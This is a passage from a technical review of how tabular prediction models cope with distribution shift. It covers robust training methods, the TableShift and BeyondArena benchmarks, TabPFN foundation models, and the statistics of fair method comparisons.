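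These samples show that a table can contain rows that support a very different relation from the overall one. They don't measure how often such bias occurs, because Rezaeimanesh and colleagues kept only samples that lowered AUROC or R² by at least 0.1. If the selection had depended only on the features, an analyst could correct it by weighting. When selection also depends on the outcome, the analyst cannot identify the correct weighting from the biased sample. DRO instead prepares the model for many weightings, which is useful if the true one is among them.

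Reweighting the training data cannot reproduce some concept shifts. No weights can give a positive churn rate to a segment where nobody has churned, or show how customers respond to a discount above 20% if no past customer received one. Group DRO covers fewer shifts still, because it considers only mixtures of the training groups. In any such mixture, the churn rate for customers with given features lies between the lowest and highest rates that those groups had. If big discounts went with more churn among otherwise similar customers in every region, Group DRO over regions does not prepare a model for a shift where they go with less churn.

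### Relations that hold in every domain

Domain generalization trains on several known domains so that the model works on an unseen one. Group DRO is one such method, and many others look for features or relations that stay the same across the domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation Φ of the inputs for which one classifier w is the best in every domain:

min_{Φ,w} Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) for every domain e

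Here Rₑ is the average loss in domain e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w. Suppose missed payments predict default equally well in every region, but a certain phone contract is associated with default in one region and with repayment in another. No single classifier that uses the contract is the best in both regions, so IRM should learn to ignore it. This works only if the unreliable feature's relationship to the outcome differs across the training domains. If big discounts were associated with churn in every month before the campaign, nothing in the training data would lead IRM to discard them.

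Other methods align the distributions of the network's internal features across domains. CORAL computes the covariance matrix of those features in each domain and penalises the squared differences between the matrices. Adversarial alignment trains a second network to predict which domain a row came from, while the first network learns features that make this prediction difficult.

Alignment can do harm when the outcome's frequency differs between domains. Suppose churn is 10% in one region and 30% in another. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, the model flags the same share of customers, s, in each. Its error rate is then at least |s − 10%| in the first region and |30% − s| in the second, so the two rates add up to at least 20%. More data does not remove this limit. The limit is looser when the method falls short of the exact alignment its penalty is meant to produce.

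*Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (Ying, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that constructs new features, such as sums and products of the original ones, and favours combinations whose predicted performance changes little when the combination varies slightly. With random forests making the predictions, the method beat ten other ways of constructing features on 12 of 16 datasets and tied for best on three more. The main comparison does not include a model trained on just the original features, so it does not show whether constructing features was worthwhile. The method also standardises the training and test data, apparently each with its own mean and spread. This can correct for a harmless change of units, but if every customer spends less, it hides the real fall in spending.

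### Simpler forms of caution

Regularization adds a penalty for complexity to the loss, such as a multiple of the squared weights. Boosted trees can be limited in similar ways, by using shallower trees, requiring more rows per leaf or shrinking each tree's contribution. For a linear model, penalising weights is closely related to training against small movements of the rows, as the Wasserstein example shows. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* recommends regularization, smoothing or simpler models when a firm expects concept shift, but its experiments do not test whether simpler models do better on the churn data.

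A monotonic constraint forces a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost all offer such constraints. A lender might require that predicted default risk never fall as missed payments rise. This protects the model from accidents of sampling, like the reversed coefficients that Rezaeimanesh and colleagues deliberately produced, and makes it more predictable where the data are sparse. But the constraint needs to come from knowledge that will remain true. Analysts at the e-commerce company could reasonably have required predicted churn to rise with discount size, because churn did so in their data, but the campaign would have made that constraint harmful.

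Analysts can also drop unstable features. They fit the model separately to several past periods and look for features whose effect changes sign or size. They then compare models with and without those features on a later period, because an unstable feature may still be useful on average. Like IRM, this procedure cannot identify a feature that was stable in the past but is about to change.

### TableShift's 15 tasks and 19 methods

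TableShift (2023) was a large early test of robust training on tables. Gardner and colleagues compared three libraries of boosted trees, six kinds of neural network with ordinary training, and ten robustness methods, including CVaR and chi-squared DRO, Group DRO, IRM, CORAL and adversarial alignment. They tuned every method with 100 trials per task and chose the settings with the best accuracy on data from the training distribution.

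In each task, the test data include a type of case that is absent from the training data. The table shows how often the positive outcome occurs in familiar and new data, and how much accuracy is lost on the new data by whichever of tuned XGBoost and LightGBM did better on familiar validation data. All numbers are percentages or percentage points.

| Task | What is new | Familiar rate | New rate | Change | Accuracy lost |
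|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct | school | 69.5 | 43.7 | 25.8 | 34.49 |
| Home-equity loan repayment | external risk score | 25.5 | 56.9 | 31.4 | 22.58 |
| Public health insurance | disability status | 22.4 | 63.6 | 41.2 | 14.46 |
| Low college completion | type of college | 12.7 | 31.1 | 18.4 | 11.16 |
| Death in intensive care | insurance type | 8.5 | 12.4 | 3.9 | 6.30 |
| Sepsis | length of stay | 1.2 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.05 |
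| Hospital readmission | admission source | 41.6 | 49.4 | 7.8 | 5.94 |
| Lead in children's blood | poverty level | 2.9 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 5.12 |
| Diabetes | race | 12.7 | 17.4 | 4.7 | 4.48 |
| Hypertension | body-mass category | 40.2 | 58.4 | 18.2 | 4.36 |
| Long intensive-care stay | insurance type | 39.8 | 45.6 | 5.8 | 3.39 |
| Voting | region | 80.4 | 75.4 | 5.0 | 2.58 |
| Food stamps | region | 19.1 | 22.0 | 2.9 | 2.39 |
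| Unemployment | education | 3.4 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 1.28 |
| High income | region | 32.1 | 39.8 | 7.7 | 1.25 |

The tasks are deliberately hard. Where several splits seemed plausible, Gardner and colleagues used those on which their tree models lost the most accuracy, which puts trees at a slight disadvantage in the comparison. None of the tasks is split by time, so they do not test the kind of shift that a firm with an ageing model faces.

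### Did robust methods narrow the gaps?

Gardner and colleagues report that no method consistently beat boosted trees. They also conclude that robust methods narrowed the gaps by doing worse on familiar data, but the accuracies for individual tasks support this less strongly than the first conclusion.

But the averages behind that conclusion cover different tasks for different methods. Group DRO, IRM, CORAL and similar methods did not run on the task with unfamiliar schools, because each of the roughly 700 schools in the training data would have needed its own domain. That task has the largest gap, and the averages for trees and the plain neural network include it. In the published averages, the plain network's gap is 7.1 points and Group DRO's is 4.1. On the nine tasks with several training domains that both methods completed, the plain network's gap is 4.0 points and Group DRO's is 4.1.

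| Method (average of the same nine tasks) | Familiar data | New data | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3% | 81.8% | 3.5 |
| XGBoost | 84.9% | 80.5% | 4.5 |
| LightGBM | 84.7% | 80.3% | 4.4 |
| Plain neural network | 83.5% | 79.5% | 4.0 |
| DRO (CVaR or chi-squared) | 83.3% | 79.4% | 3.9 |
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | 4.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4% | 77.7% | 4.7 |
| Adversarial alignment | 81.6% | 76.9% | 4.6 |
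| IRM | 80.0% | 74.9% | 5.1 |

On these tasks, the invariance methods were less accurate than the plain network on both kinds of data and had larger gaps between the two. DRO and Group DRO performed almost the same as the plain network. Small differences mean little here, because on the college task, three runs of one network that differed only in random seed had accuracies between 83.0% and 85.9% on new data.

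Group DRO did no better with stronger networks. Gardner and colleagues combined it with three other architectures on five tasks and compared each combination with ordinary training. Group DRO had higher accuracy on new data in four of the 15 comparisons, lower in seven and the same in four.

Measuring performance by accuracy may have hidden some benefits. On the loan, sepsis and lead tasks, most methods scored exactly the same as a rule that always predicts the more common training outcome, so these tasks barely distinguish between methods. Accuracy also counts every error equally, so it doesn't reflect whether a model, like model B, makes less extreme mistakes. CVaR calculated from the same errors doesn't reflect this either. If two classifiers are wrong on 10% and 12% of cases, their error rates on the worst half are 20% and 24%, so CVaR ranks them in the same order as ordinary accuracy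 does.

An earlier comparison suggests that choosing settings by accuracy on familiar data is not unfair to DRO, even though it favours small uncertainty sets. *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data* (Gardner, 2024) includes a study of worst-group accuracy on eight tables. Chi-squared DRO and Group DRO models chosen by their CVaR had significantly lower worst-group accuracy than those chosen by overall accuracy. Boosted trees did about equally well under either rule. Their trade-off between overall and worst-group accuracy was comparable to or better than that of the best robust methods, and they were less sensitive to their settings.

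### Accuracy on familiar data and outcome frequency

Across all tasks and methods in TableShift, accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on new data. Gardner and colleagues infer that improving the first is likely to improve the second. But much of the correlation probably reflects differences between tasks. Almost any model predicts unemployment accurately, because few people are unemployed, while readmission is hard to predict on both familiar and new data. Within a single task, the most accurate model on familiar data may do poorly on new data. In the loan task, the neural network ResNet had the highest accuracy on familiar data, at 74.8%, but only 43.1% on new data, while CatBoost had 72.7% and 58.2%. WhyShift also found that the two accuracies were weakly related in several pairs of populations where the relation between features and outcome had changed.

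The table of tasks also allows a check on the link between gaps and outcome frequencies. If a model's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, as in the earlier base-rate example, its accuracy changes by

change in base rate × (sensitivity − specificity)

Since the second factor lies between −1 and 1, the accuracy lost cannot exceed the change in base rate. The loss is smaller than that change in 12 of the 15 tasks and about equal to it in the lead task. For public health insurance, XGBoost's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.1%. A model with a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 88% in both populations would have had the same two accuracies without becoming worse at telling the two outcomes apart.

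Most of TableShift's gaps are therefore not by themselves evidence that the models became worse at telling the classes apart, although something other than the base rate may also have changed. The school task is an exception. Its 34.49-point loss exceeds the 25.8-point change in base rate, so the model must have become worse at recognising correct answers, incorrect answers, or both. Its accuracy at the new schools was 59.1%, compared with 56.3% for predicting that every answer would be wrong.

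Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between performance gaps and concept shift, which seems to conflict with WhyShift's finding that changes in P(Y|X) caused most of the large losses. But their measure of concept shift compares a network's internal features on familiar and new inputs without using the new outcomes, so it cannot directly detect a change in P(Y|X). It also correlates at 0.99 with their measure of covariate shift. Since WhyShift can count label shift as a change in P(Y|X), some of the same changes may appear under different names in the two benchmarks.

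### Robust training on churn and intensive-care data

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* criticises TableShift for a different reason. It argues that the benchmark is deliberately designed to contain stable features that models can learn, which leaves robustness to concept shift largely untested. But the selection criteria Gardner and colleagues list include real data and a significant gap, not stable features. The school task is also hard to explain by a change of inputs or base rate alone. The lack of temporal splits is a stronger objection for a firm concerned with churn.

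The commentary proposes a form of DRO that includes some concept shift. For each training domain, it searches for the distribution H that maximises

E_H[loss of the current model] − γ₁C_cov − γ₂C_conc

Training alternates between two steps. The first changes the features of training rows, but not their outcomes, to raise the model's loss. The second trains the model on the original and altered rows together. C_cov grows as a row moves away from its original position in the network's internal representation. C_conc is the loss on the altered rows of a second model, trained on another domain, so it favours changes that agree with that domain's relation between features and outcome. Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ keep the set smaller.

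Moving a churner's features into a region where most customers stayed changes P(Y|X) there. But the second model was also trained only on data from before the campaign, so for churn, C_conc can reflect only disagreements between parts of that period.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on the churn data and on about 8,000 intensive-care patients from four US regions. For the patients, a recurrent network, which reads measurements in time order, predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data. They trained on three regions and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each region. The methods they compared include Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of rows; adversarial augmentation, which alters rows to raise the loss but omits the concept term; MetaReg, which learns a weight penalty that works across domains; and MLDG, which holds out some domains within each training step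 to imitate a shift. The table shows AUROC averaged over six months of new customers and over the four regions.

| Method | Churn | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.659 | 0.852 |
| Mixup | 0.660 | 0.881 |
| IRM | 0.662 | 0.881 |
| MetaReg | 0.663 | 0.893 |
| Adversarial augmentation | 0.667 | 0.883 |
| MLDG | 0.669 | 0.870 |
| Group DRO | 0.670 | 0.868 |
| DRO with both penalties | 0.689 | 0.914 |

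The proposed DRO had the highest AUROC in every month and every region. On churn, its gains over ERM ranged from 0.024 to 0.036, and its AUROC in its worst month was 0.650, compared with 0.617 for ERM. In September 2013 it scored 0.769, about halfway between the scores of the old network and one trained on new customers. Its six-month average was still below the 0.729 that ordinary training had achieved on customers from before the campaign.

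The commentary attributes the larger gains in intensive care to a shift that consists mainly of different patients, whereas the campaign also changed how customers behaved. The small amount of intensive-care data could also explain them. Each model had only about 6,000 training patients, some 600 of whom died, so a network could easily overfit, and almost any method that blends rows or constrains the weights might help. For example, Mixup gained 0.029 there but only 0.001 on churn, where the training data contain over half a million customers. Comparing each method with ERM on held-out patients from the training regions would help separate the two explanations. If DRO improved AUROC as much on those patients, its benefit would come from better regularization in general.

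The reported p-values are below 0.001 for every month and region, but the t-tests probably compare repeated training runs, so they don't measure how the improvement would vary across campaigns. The churn data contain a single campaign, and the team that ran the comparison also developed the method.

Many firms would use XGBoost, but Duan and colleagues report only plain XGBoost, and only in their before-and-after comparison, where its AUROC on the later customers was 0.010 above the plain network's. The proposed DRO improved the network's AUROC by 0.030, so the network trained with it would probably have beaten plain XGBoost too, though by less. Gardner and colleagues note that Group DRO does not combine easily with boosted trees because it requires smooth models. An analyst could still give more weight to rows from the groups with the highest losses before fitting each new tree, but neither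 team tried this.

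## How the choice of model affects robustness

Switching to another type of model is simpler than redesigning how the current one is trained. In the 2023 benchmark TableShift, no method consistently beat boosted trees, but TableShift did not include tabular foundation models, which now lead many standard benchmarks.

### Predictions outside the training range

Suppose a retailer's old data contain discounts of up to 20%. Among otherwise similar customers, churn is 20% with no discount, 25% with a 10% discount and 30% with a 20% discount. The retailer then starts offering a 67% discount.

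A boosted-tree model will predict about 30% churn for customers who get the new 67% discount. Each tree compares the discount with thresholds from the training data, all at or below 20%, so a 67% discount falls on the same side of every threshold as a 20% discount. For the same reason, a tree model of house prices can't predict prices far above those in its training data, even during a boom.

Many neural networks are piecewise linear, and the last linear piece continues beyond the edge of the training data. If the log-odds of churn keep rising at the same rate there, the network predicts about a 60% chance of churn. At more extreme input values, the predicted probability approaches 0% or 100%, so predictions can become more confident as inputs move further from the training data.

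If large discounts keep customers and only 10% of them churn, both models are wrong, and the network is further off. If churn does keep rising, the tree model underestimates it. A tree model's flat prediction limits the damage from one extreme value, but it isn't based on better information.

Tabular foundation models don't follow such a simple rule. TabPFN, a well-known family of them, is pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. For each table, the network receives some rows with their outcomes and has to predict the outcomes of the others. A firm then supplies its own rows with known outcomes as examples, along with the new rows, and gets predictions without training anything. The model's prediction for a discount of 67% therefore depends on which patterns were common in the synthetic tables.

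Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on the version released that September, describes a network that encodes a value using its standardised form, sines and cosines of that form, and its rank among the example rows. If every example discount is below 21%, discounts of 21% and 67% get the same rank, but the standardised value still shows how extreme each one is. A firm would have to test how the network combines these signals, because the design doesn't show it.

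### Updating a model by replacing its example rows

TabPFN-3.5 predicts yes-or-no outcomes through a kind of weighted vote among the example rows. If 100 equally weighted rows resemble a certain customer, and 30 of them churned, the prediction is 30%. If the firm replaces these rows with 100 recent ones, of which 60 churned, the prediction rises to 60%, although the network hasn't changed. If the firm keeps the old rows and adds the new ones, the prediction is 45%, unless a column such as the date separates old from new.

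The firm therefore still has to choose a training window, and the best choice depends on the shift. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) gave an ordinary TabPFN data from either all past periods, without dates, or only the latest period. On ten real datasets, using only the latest period lowered the F1 score on later data from 0.668 to 0.637. On eight synthetic datasets, most of which had stronger shifts, it raised the score from 0.467 to 0.574.

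Replacing rows is fast, but its speed advantage over trees depends largely on whether the trees are retuned. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 standard tables, Prior Labs measured a median preparation time of 1.8 seconds per 1,000 training rows for TabPFN-3.5, compared with 693 seconds for XGBoost with tuning and 1.9 with default settings. In the Luxembourg bank experiment, tuning once was enough. TabPFN-3.5 took 0.44 seconds to predict 1,000 new rows, and default XGBoost took 0.12.

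### BeyondArena and the effect of size

*Beyond IID* introduced BeyondArena in June 2026, a benchmark that compares 11 models on 142 datasets selected from 1,128 candidates. Three are foundation models: TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT. The eight conventional models are a linear model, five kinds of tree ensemble and two neural networks, RealMLP and TabM. Each dataset has a random, temporal or grouped test split, depending on its intended use. *Beyond IID* tried 25 random settings for each conventional model and combined the results, but ran the foundation models with default settings.

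Foundation models significantly outperformed all the others on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional model on another 20%. They did best on small tables with random test splits, but trailed the tuned conventional models overall on temporal, grouped and large data.

Dataset size explains most of the temporal result. Of the temporal datasets, 57% have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest. TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT did not run on tables that large, and the benchmark gave them the score of a default random forest on those tables. On the 120 smaller datasets, the foundation models caught up in several categories. TabICLv2 and a newer model, TabPFN-3, ran on the large tables and fell far behind, so the substituted scores explain only part of the result.

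To separate the effects of test type, number of rows and columns, and feature types, *Beyond IID* fitted a linear model that uses them to predict the rank of the best foundation model on each dataset. Only a grouped test and having more than 100,000 training rows had a significant effect.

Changes over time may still harm foundation models. BeyondArena has only 9 or 10 temporal datasets with up to 100,000 rows, so a moderate disadvantage could easily go undetected. The published percentages and the total of 22 large datasets imply this count, along with an overall total of either 21 or 23 temporal datasets.

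### Why a ranking does not measure degradation

BeyondArena reports two summary scores. Elo, which comes from chess, is based on how often one model beats another. If two models have ratings E_A and E_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

BeyondArena assigns 1,000 points to XGBoost with default settings, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. The other score, improvability, is the percentage by which switching to the best model for that dataset would reduce a model's error.

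Both scores can stay the same while every model gets worse. In the following example, the error is 1 minus AUROC.

| | Familiar data | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of model A | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| AUROC of model B | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Winner | A | A |
| Improvability of model B | 10% | 10% |

Model B has lost a third of its margin above 0.5, but neither its record against A nor its improvability shows this. A model can also have a lower Elo on temporal datasets only because other models do better on those tasks. Measuring degradation requires comparing each model's score under shift with its score on familiar rows from the same task, as the shift gap does. Improvability also exaggerates differences on easy tasks. For example, a model with an AUROC of 0.997 has an improvability of 33% if the best model reaches 0.998.

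### TabPFN-3.5 and the group identifier

In September, Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned networks were still better on grouped, temporal and large data, but by a smaller margin than before. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models in both temporal and grouped tests. The error bars are wide for the smaller categories.

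The grouped result depends partly on a change Prior Labs made to the procedure. When rows of the same group can have different outcomes, BeyondArena removes the column that identifies the group, such as the hospital or customer number, so that models don't overfit to it. Prior Labs put the column back for its own models and for TabFM, a foundation model from Google. The table shows Elo on grouped data.

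| Data and model | Without identifier | With identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 rows: TabPFN-3.5 | 1240 | 1288 |
| Up to 100,000 rows: TabPFN-3 | 1139 | 1176 |
| Up to 100,000 rows: TabFM | 1167 | 1187 |
| All sizes: TabPFN-3.5 | 1187 | 1267 |
| All sizes: TabPFN-3 | 1078 | 1108 |

With the identifier, TabPFN-3.5 rose from sixth place to first on the smaller tables and from ninth to fourth on all grouped data. It led TabPFN-3 by about 100 points on the smaller tables with or without the identifier.

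Including the group identifier does not reveal test outcomes, because the test groups are absent from the training data. The column shows which training rows belong together, which may help a model separate the peculiarities of one hospital from patterns common to all. Prior Labs argues that tuned models already benefit from this information, because BeyondArena keeps groups together when choosing the models' settings. *Beyond IID* had already found that removing the column put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage.

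But the comparison isn't quite even. Prior Labs tried several encodings of the identifier and kept the one that worked best on the benchmark. It found no gain from them on the conventional models, but it tried only default settings, so tuned versions might still have improved. Prior Labs also included more grouped data in the synthetic training tables, with test rows from a new group. This may make the model more robust, but the change targeted a weakness that had just shown up on BeyondArena, so a test on other grouped data would be more convincing.

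Prior Labs also employs several of the people who created the BeyondArena benchmark. Five of the benchmark's ten authors are listed as contributors to TabPFN-3.5, and others helped develop the rival models RealMLP and TabICLv2. *Beyond IID* discloses these interests, and its results on large and grouped data were unfavourable to its authors' foundation models.

### Learning from simulated drift

An ordinary TabPFN learns from synthetic tables in which the relation between features and outcome stays fixed. Helli and colleagues changed this in Drift-Resilient TabPFN. They produced each of its training tables as follows:

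1. Draw a random causal model, in which each variable is a weighted combination of others passed through a simple function. Choose some variables as features and one as the outcome.
2. Draw another random network that takes the date as its input and gives changes to a few of those weights.
3. Generate rows for successive periods while the weights change.
4. Give the model the earlier rows with their outcomes and ask it to predict those of the later rows.

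Depending on which weights change, the table has a covariate, label or concept shift, or a mixture. Training on about 30 million such tables teaches the model to detect a trend in the example rows and continue it. In one artificial test, the boundary between the classes moved over time. Given examples from periods 0 to 3, the model moved its boundary along when predicting periods 4 to 6 and became less confident about the more distant periods. Ordinary TabPFN mostly kept the old boundary, even though it was also given the dates.

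Helli and colleagues compared the method with boosted trees, neural networks and ordinary TabPFN on data from after the training period.

| | Strongest rival | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data: AUROC | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| Synthetic data: accuracy | 66.5% | 75.4% |
| Synthetic data: calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Real data: AUROC | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Real data: accuracy | 71.2% | 73.6% |
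| Real data: calibration error | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The main published result is a rise in AUROC from 0.786 to 0.832 over all 18 datasets, but almost all of the gain comes from the eight synthetic ones. On real data, AUROC rose by 0.002, which is far smaller than the uncertainty. Accuracy and calibration improved more than AUROC.

This experiment, unlike BeyondArena, also scored the models on held-out rows from the training period. On the real datasets, the AUROC of Drift-Resilient TabPFN fell from 0.887 on those rows to 0.822 on later ones. Ordinary TabPFN scored between 0.867 and 0.894 on the held-out rows, depending on which examples it received, and at most 0.820 on the later ones. The AUROC of both models therefore fell by a similar amount.

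Real shifts are probably less regular than simulated ones, as Helli and colleagues acknowledge. Past trends also can't be used to predict a company's first "buy one, get two free" campaign. The method handles only small tables, so some of the real datasets had to be cut down. It is still unclear from later comparisons how useful the method is. BeyondArena's 11 models don't include it, and Cai and Ye left such methods out of their tests on TabReD because they need a lot of computation and are specific to one type of network.

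### Giving a model the date

When a model predicts the future, the dates it is given fall outside its training range. A tree model treats every future date like the latest date in its training data, while a network may extend an accidental trend. In Cai and Ye's experiments, adding the date as a plain number made three networks 0.05% worse on average, and splitting it into year, month, day and smaller units made them 0.39% worse.

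A periodic encoding avoids part of this problem. For a cycle of length T, such as a week or a year, Cai and Ye gave the network the values

sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), for k = 1, 2, …

where t is the time. Next January is a new date, but its position in the year is familiar. A separate, optional term represents the long-term trend. The encoding improved results by an average of 0.54%, mostly because a plain network gained 1.31%. A network that already used numerical embeddings gained only 0.01%.

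These gains are smaller than the 2.18% gain from training on the latest rows. With that change, CatBoost had the best average rank of the 11 methods (2.1), followed by XGBoost (3.4), TabM (4.0), which averages several networks, and LightGBM (4.4).

The meaning of a feature can also drift. A salary of $60,000 may be high in one year and average ten years later. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, therefore let a network adjust each feature according to the date:

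adjusted x = γ(t) × g(x, λ(t)) + β(t)

Here β shifts the values, γ stretches them, and g is a power transformation that makes them more or less skewed, depending on λ. The network can learn settings that turn a salary into something closer to its position among salaries at the time. The method reportedly handled temporal shifts effectively in benchmark tests.

Such an adjustment helps if the outcome depends on relative salary. If it depends on whether the borrower can afford a fixed monthly payment, the dollar amount matters and the adjustment could hide it. The network also calculates its settings from the date alone, so the settings for future dates are extrapolated from past ones.

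### Enterprise tables and public benchmarks

A company's own tables may also differ from the tables researchers use to compare models. Kim, Schambach and colleagues (2026) examined this at the business software company SAP in *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks*. (This is not the Kim who adapted a foundation model with Group DRO.) SAP's *Featured research* lists the study as a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

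The researchers sampled 2,000 prediction tasks from SAP's internal data and kept the 557 that were neither trivial nor unpredictable. They compared these with 276 public tasks. Most features in the enterprise tables were strings, such as names, categories and codes, whereas most public benchmarks had mainly numeric features. The enterprise tables were also more repetitive, and their outcomes often had many possible values, some very rare.

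These differences changed the ranking of models. TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 did very well on the public tasks but fell behind an untuned random forest on the enterprise ones. ConTextTab, a foundation model that uses a language model to read strings, did well on enterprise data and slightly less well on public data. AutoGluon, a system that combines many models, ranked about equally well on both.

Numeric codes could plausibly explain the difference. In an example from Kim and colleagues, material number 1000023 may be a turbine at one company and a cardboard box at another. Similarly, a column of quantities may mix pieces, tons and hours. A model that treats such columns as ordinary numbers will look for patterns that do not exist. However, all models ran with default preprocessing, so a firm that prepared its tables carefully might see smaller differences.

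The study provides little evidence about robustness over time, because the researchers split the rows at random unless a benchmark came with its own split. They also report more covariate drift in the enterprise data, but they measured it by how well the training and test parts compress, which can be equal even when the two parts contain very different customers.

All five researchers worked at SAP, which developed ConTextTab. According to *Tabular Foundation Models Are Having Their Moment. Should You Pay Attention?*, an overview by the analyst firm BARC, SAP had also announced in May 2026 that it was acquiring Prior Labs, the developer of TabPFN. SAP therefore had an interest in one of the models that did well on its data and in one that did badly.

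## What comparative experiments can and cannot establish

SAP has an interest in some of the models it compared, which is a reason to read its results carefully. But a comparison can mislead even when the researchers have no stake in the outcome. For example, one method may have been tuned for more rounds than the others, or all of them may have been tested under only one distribution shift.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

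A difference in performance between two methods is evidence about the methods only if they were compared under the same conditions. Five conditions matter most when comparing methods for handling distribution shift.

| Condition | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Data stream | One method gets easier cases |
| Tuning effort | One method has better settings or luckier scores |
| Number of retrainings | More retraining looks like better timing |
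| Labels | One method learns from outcomes that the other never had |
| Delays | One method reacts to outcomes before a firm would know them |

Dasari ran every retraining policy on identical streams, so comparing policies within each stream removes the effect of how difficult that stream is. This matters because conditions varied widely between runs. On the network-traffic data, the accuracy of frozen models after the shift had a standard deviation of 14 points across runs with a schedule and 19 points across runs with an error trigger, while the average difference between the two policies was under 9 points.

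If one method is tuned more than another, it may end up with better settings, and its best score is also more likely to be too high by chance. If all settings of a method are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent error of about 1 point, the best of five settings will score on average 1.2 points above the true accuracy, and the best of 100 will score 2.5 points above it. Testing the chosen setting on fresh data removes this second effect, because the setting was not chosen for its score on those data.

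Whether models should be tuned equally depends on the question, however. *Beyond IID* tuned the conventional models but not the foundation models. This suits a comparison of how well each kind of model works in normal use, but it doesn't show which would work best with equal tuning effort.

Unlike the schedule, Dasari's triggers needed tuning. Among thresholds that gave at most one false alarm before an abrupt shift, Dasari chose those with the shortest detection delay and broke ties by accuracy after the shift. The triggers therefore benefited somewhat from results that a firm would not have in advance, but the schedule still beat them on abrupt shifts.

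Dasari allowed every policy the same maximum number of retrainings, but ADWIN often used less than half of its allowance. Testing the effect of timing alone requires policies that retrain the same number of times.

A comparison can also test every method under the same unrealistic conditions. In Dasari's experiments, outcomes were available immediately to all the retraining policies. A delay would probably harm error-triggered retraining more than scheduled retraining, because the timing of scheduled retraining doesn't depend on recent outcomes.

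### Counting shifts instead of rows

Suppose an experiment compares two methods on k shifts with m rows each. If the true advantage of one method varies between shifts with standard deviation τ, and the difference in their scores varies between rows with standard deviation σ, the average advantage has a standard error of

√(τ²/k + σ²/(km))

Adding rows reduces only the second term. Suppose τ is 2 percentage points and exactly one of the two models is right on 16% of rows, which makes σ about 40 points. With three shifts of 10,000 rows each, the standard error is 1.18 points. Increasing each shift to a million rows lowers it only to 1.15, while spreading the original 30,000 rows over 12 shifts lowers it to 0.62.

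The sign test treats each shift as one observation and counts only which method won. If two methods are equally good and ties don't occur, the probability that one of them wins on all n shifts is 2 × (½)ⁿ, which is the two-sided p-value for that result.

| Shifts, all won by the same method | p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

Significance at the usual 5% level therefore requires at least six shifts, even if one method wins every time. With 10 shifts a method has to win nine, and with 15 it has to win 12. The test also misses many real advantages. A method that wins on 70% of all shifts would win at least 12 of 15 only about 30% of the time. A t-test also uses the size of each difference, so it can reach significance with three shifts, but only by assuming that the differences are normally distributed, which three values are too few to check.

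Many experiments contain fewer independent shifts than a reader might infer from their tables. Dasari's results for each policy on the loan data come from 81 runs on only three pairs of years. The ten random seeds for the simulated data produce independent streams, but all from one artificial generator.

In *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, the proposed distributionally robust optimization (DRO) method won in all six months of churn data. Six independent wins would give a p-value of 0.031 in a two-sided sign test, but all six months followed the same promotion at the same company, so they are closer to one observation than to six. The method also won in all four hospital regions. Four independent wins would give a p-value of 0.125, but these were not fully independent because each test used the other three regions for training.

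Chance can also make one model look better than another within a single dataset. *Beyond IID* uses up to 60 splits per dataset to reduce noise, but for datasets with three or fewer splits, it counts a model that wins on every split as significantly better. With three independent splits and two equally good models, one of the models will win on all three a quarter of the time.

### Tuning on the target data

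Researchers can also spoil a comparison by choosing model settings on the data they use for the final test. A firm can't tune a model this way before launch, because it has no outcomes from the new conditions yet.

The standard demonstration is an image recognition study, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, a test suite with nine training methods and seven datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs and cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time and trained on the others with 20 random settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, which required training 45,900 neural networks in total.

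They compared three ways to choose among the settings. The first uses validation rows from the training domains. The second holds out each training domain in turn, as Duan and colleagues did for the churn model. The third uses validation rows from the hidden target domain. The table shows accuracy on the target domains, on average and for Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label differs between domains.

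| Data for choosing settings | ERM, average | Best other method, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Target domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM was no better than ERM when the settings were chosen using the training domains, but it was 11.7 points better when they were chosen using the target. Reporting only the target-tuned result would have made IRM look like a large improvement. Colored MNIST also explains why IRM's target-tuned average over all seven datasets was slightly higher than ERM's (69.2% versus 68.9%), since IRM was 1.8 points worse on average on the other six.

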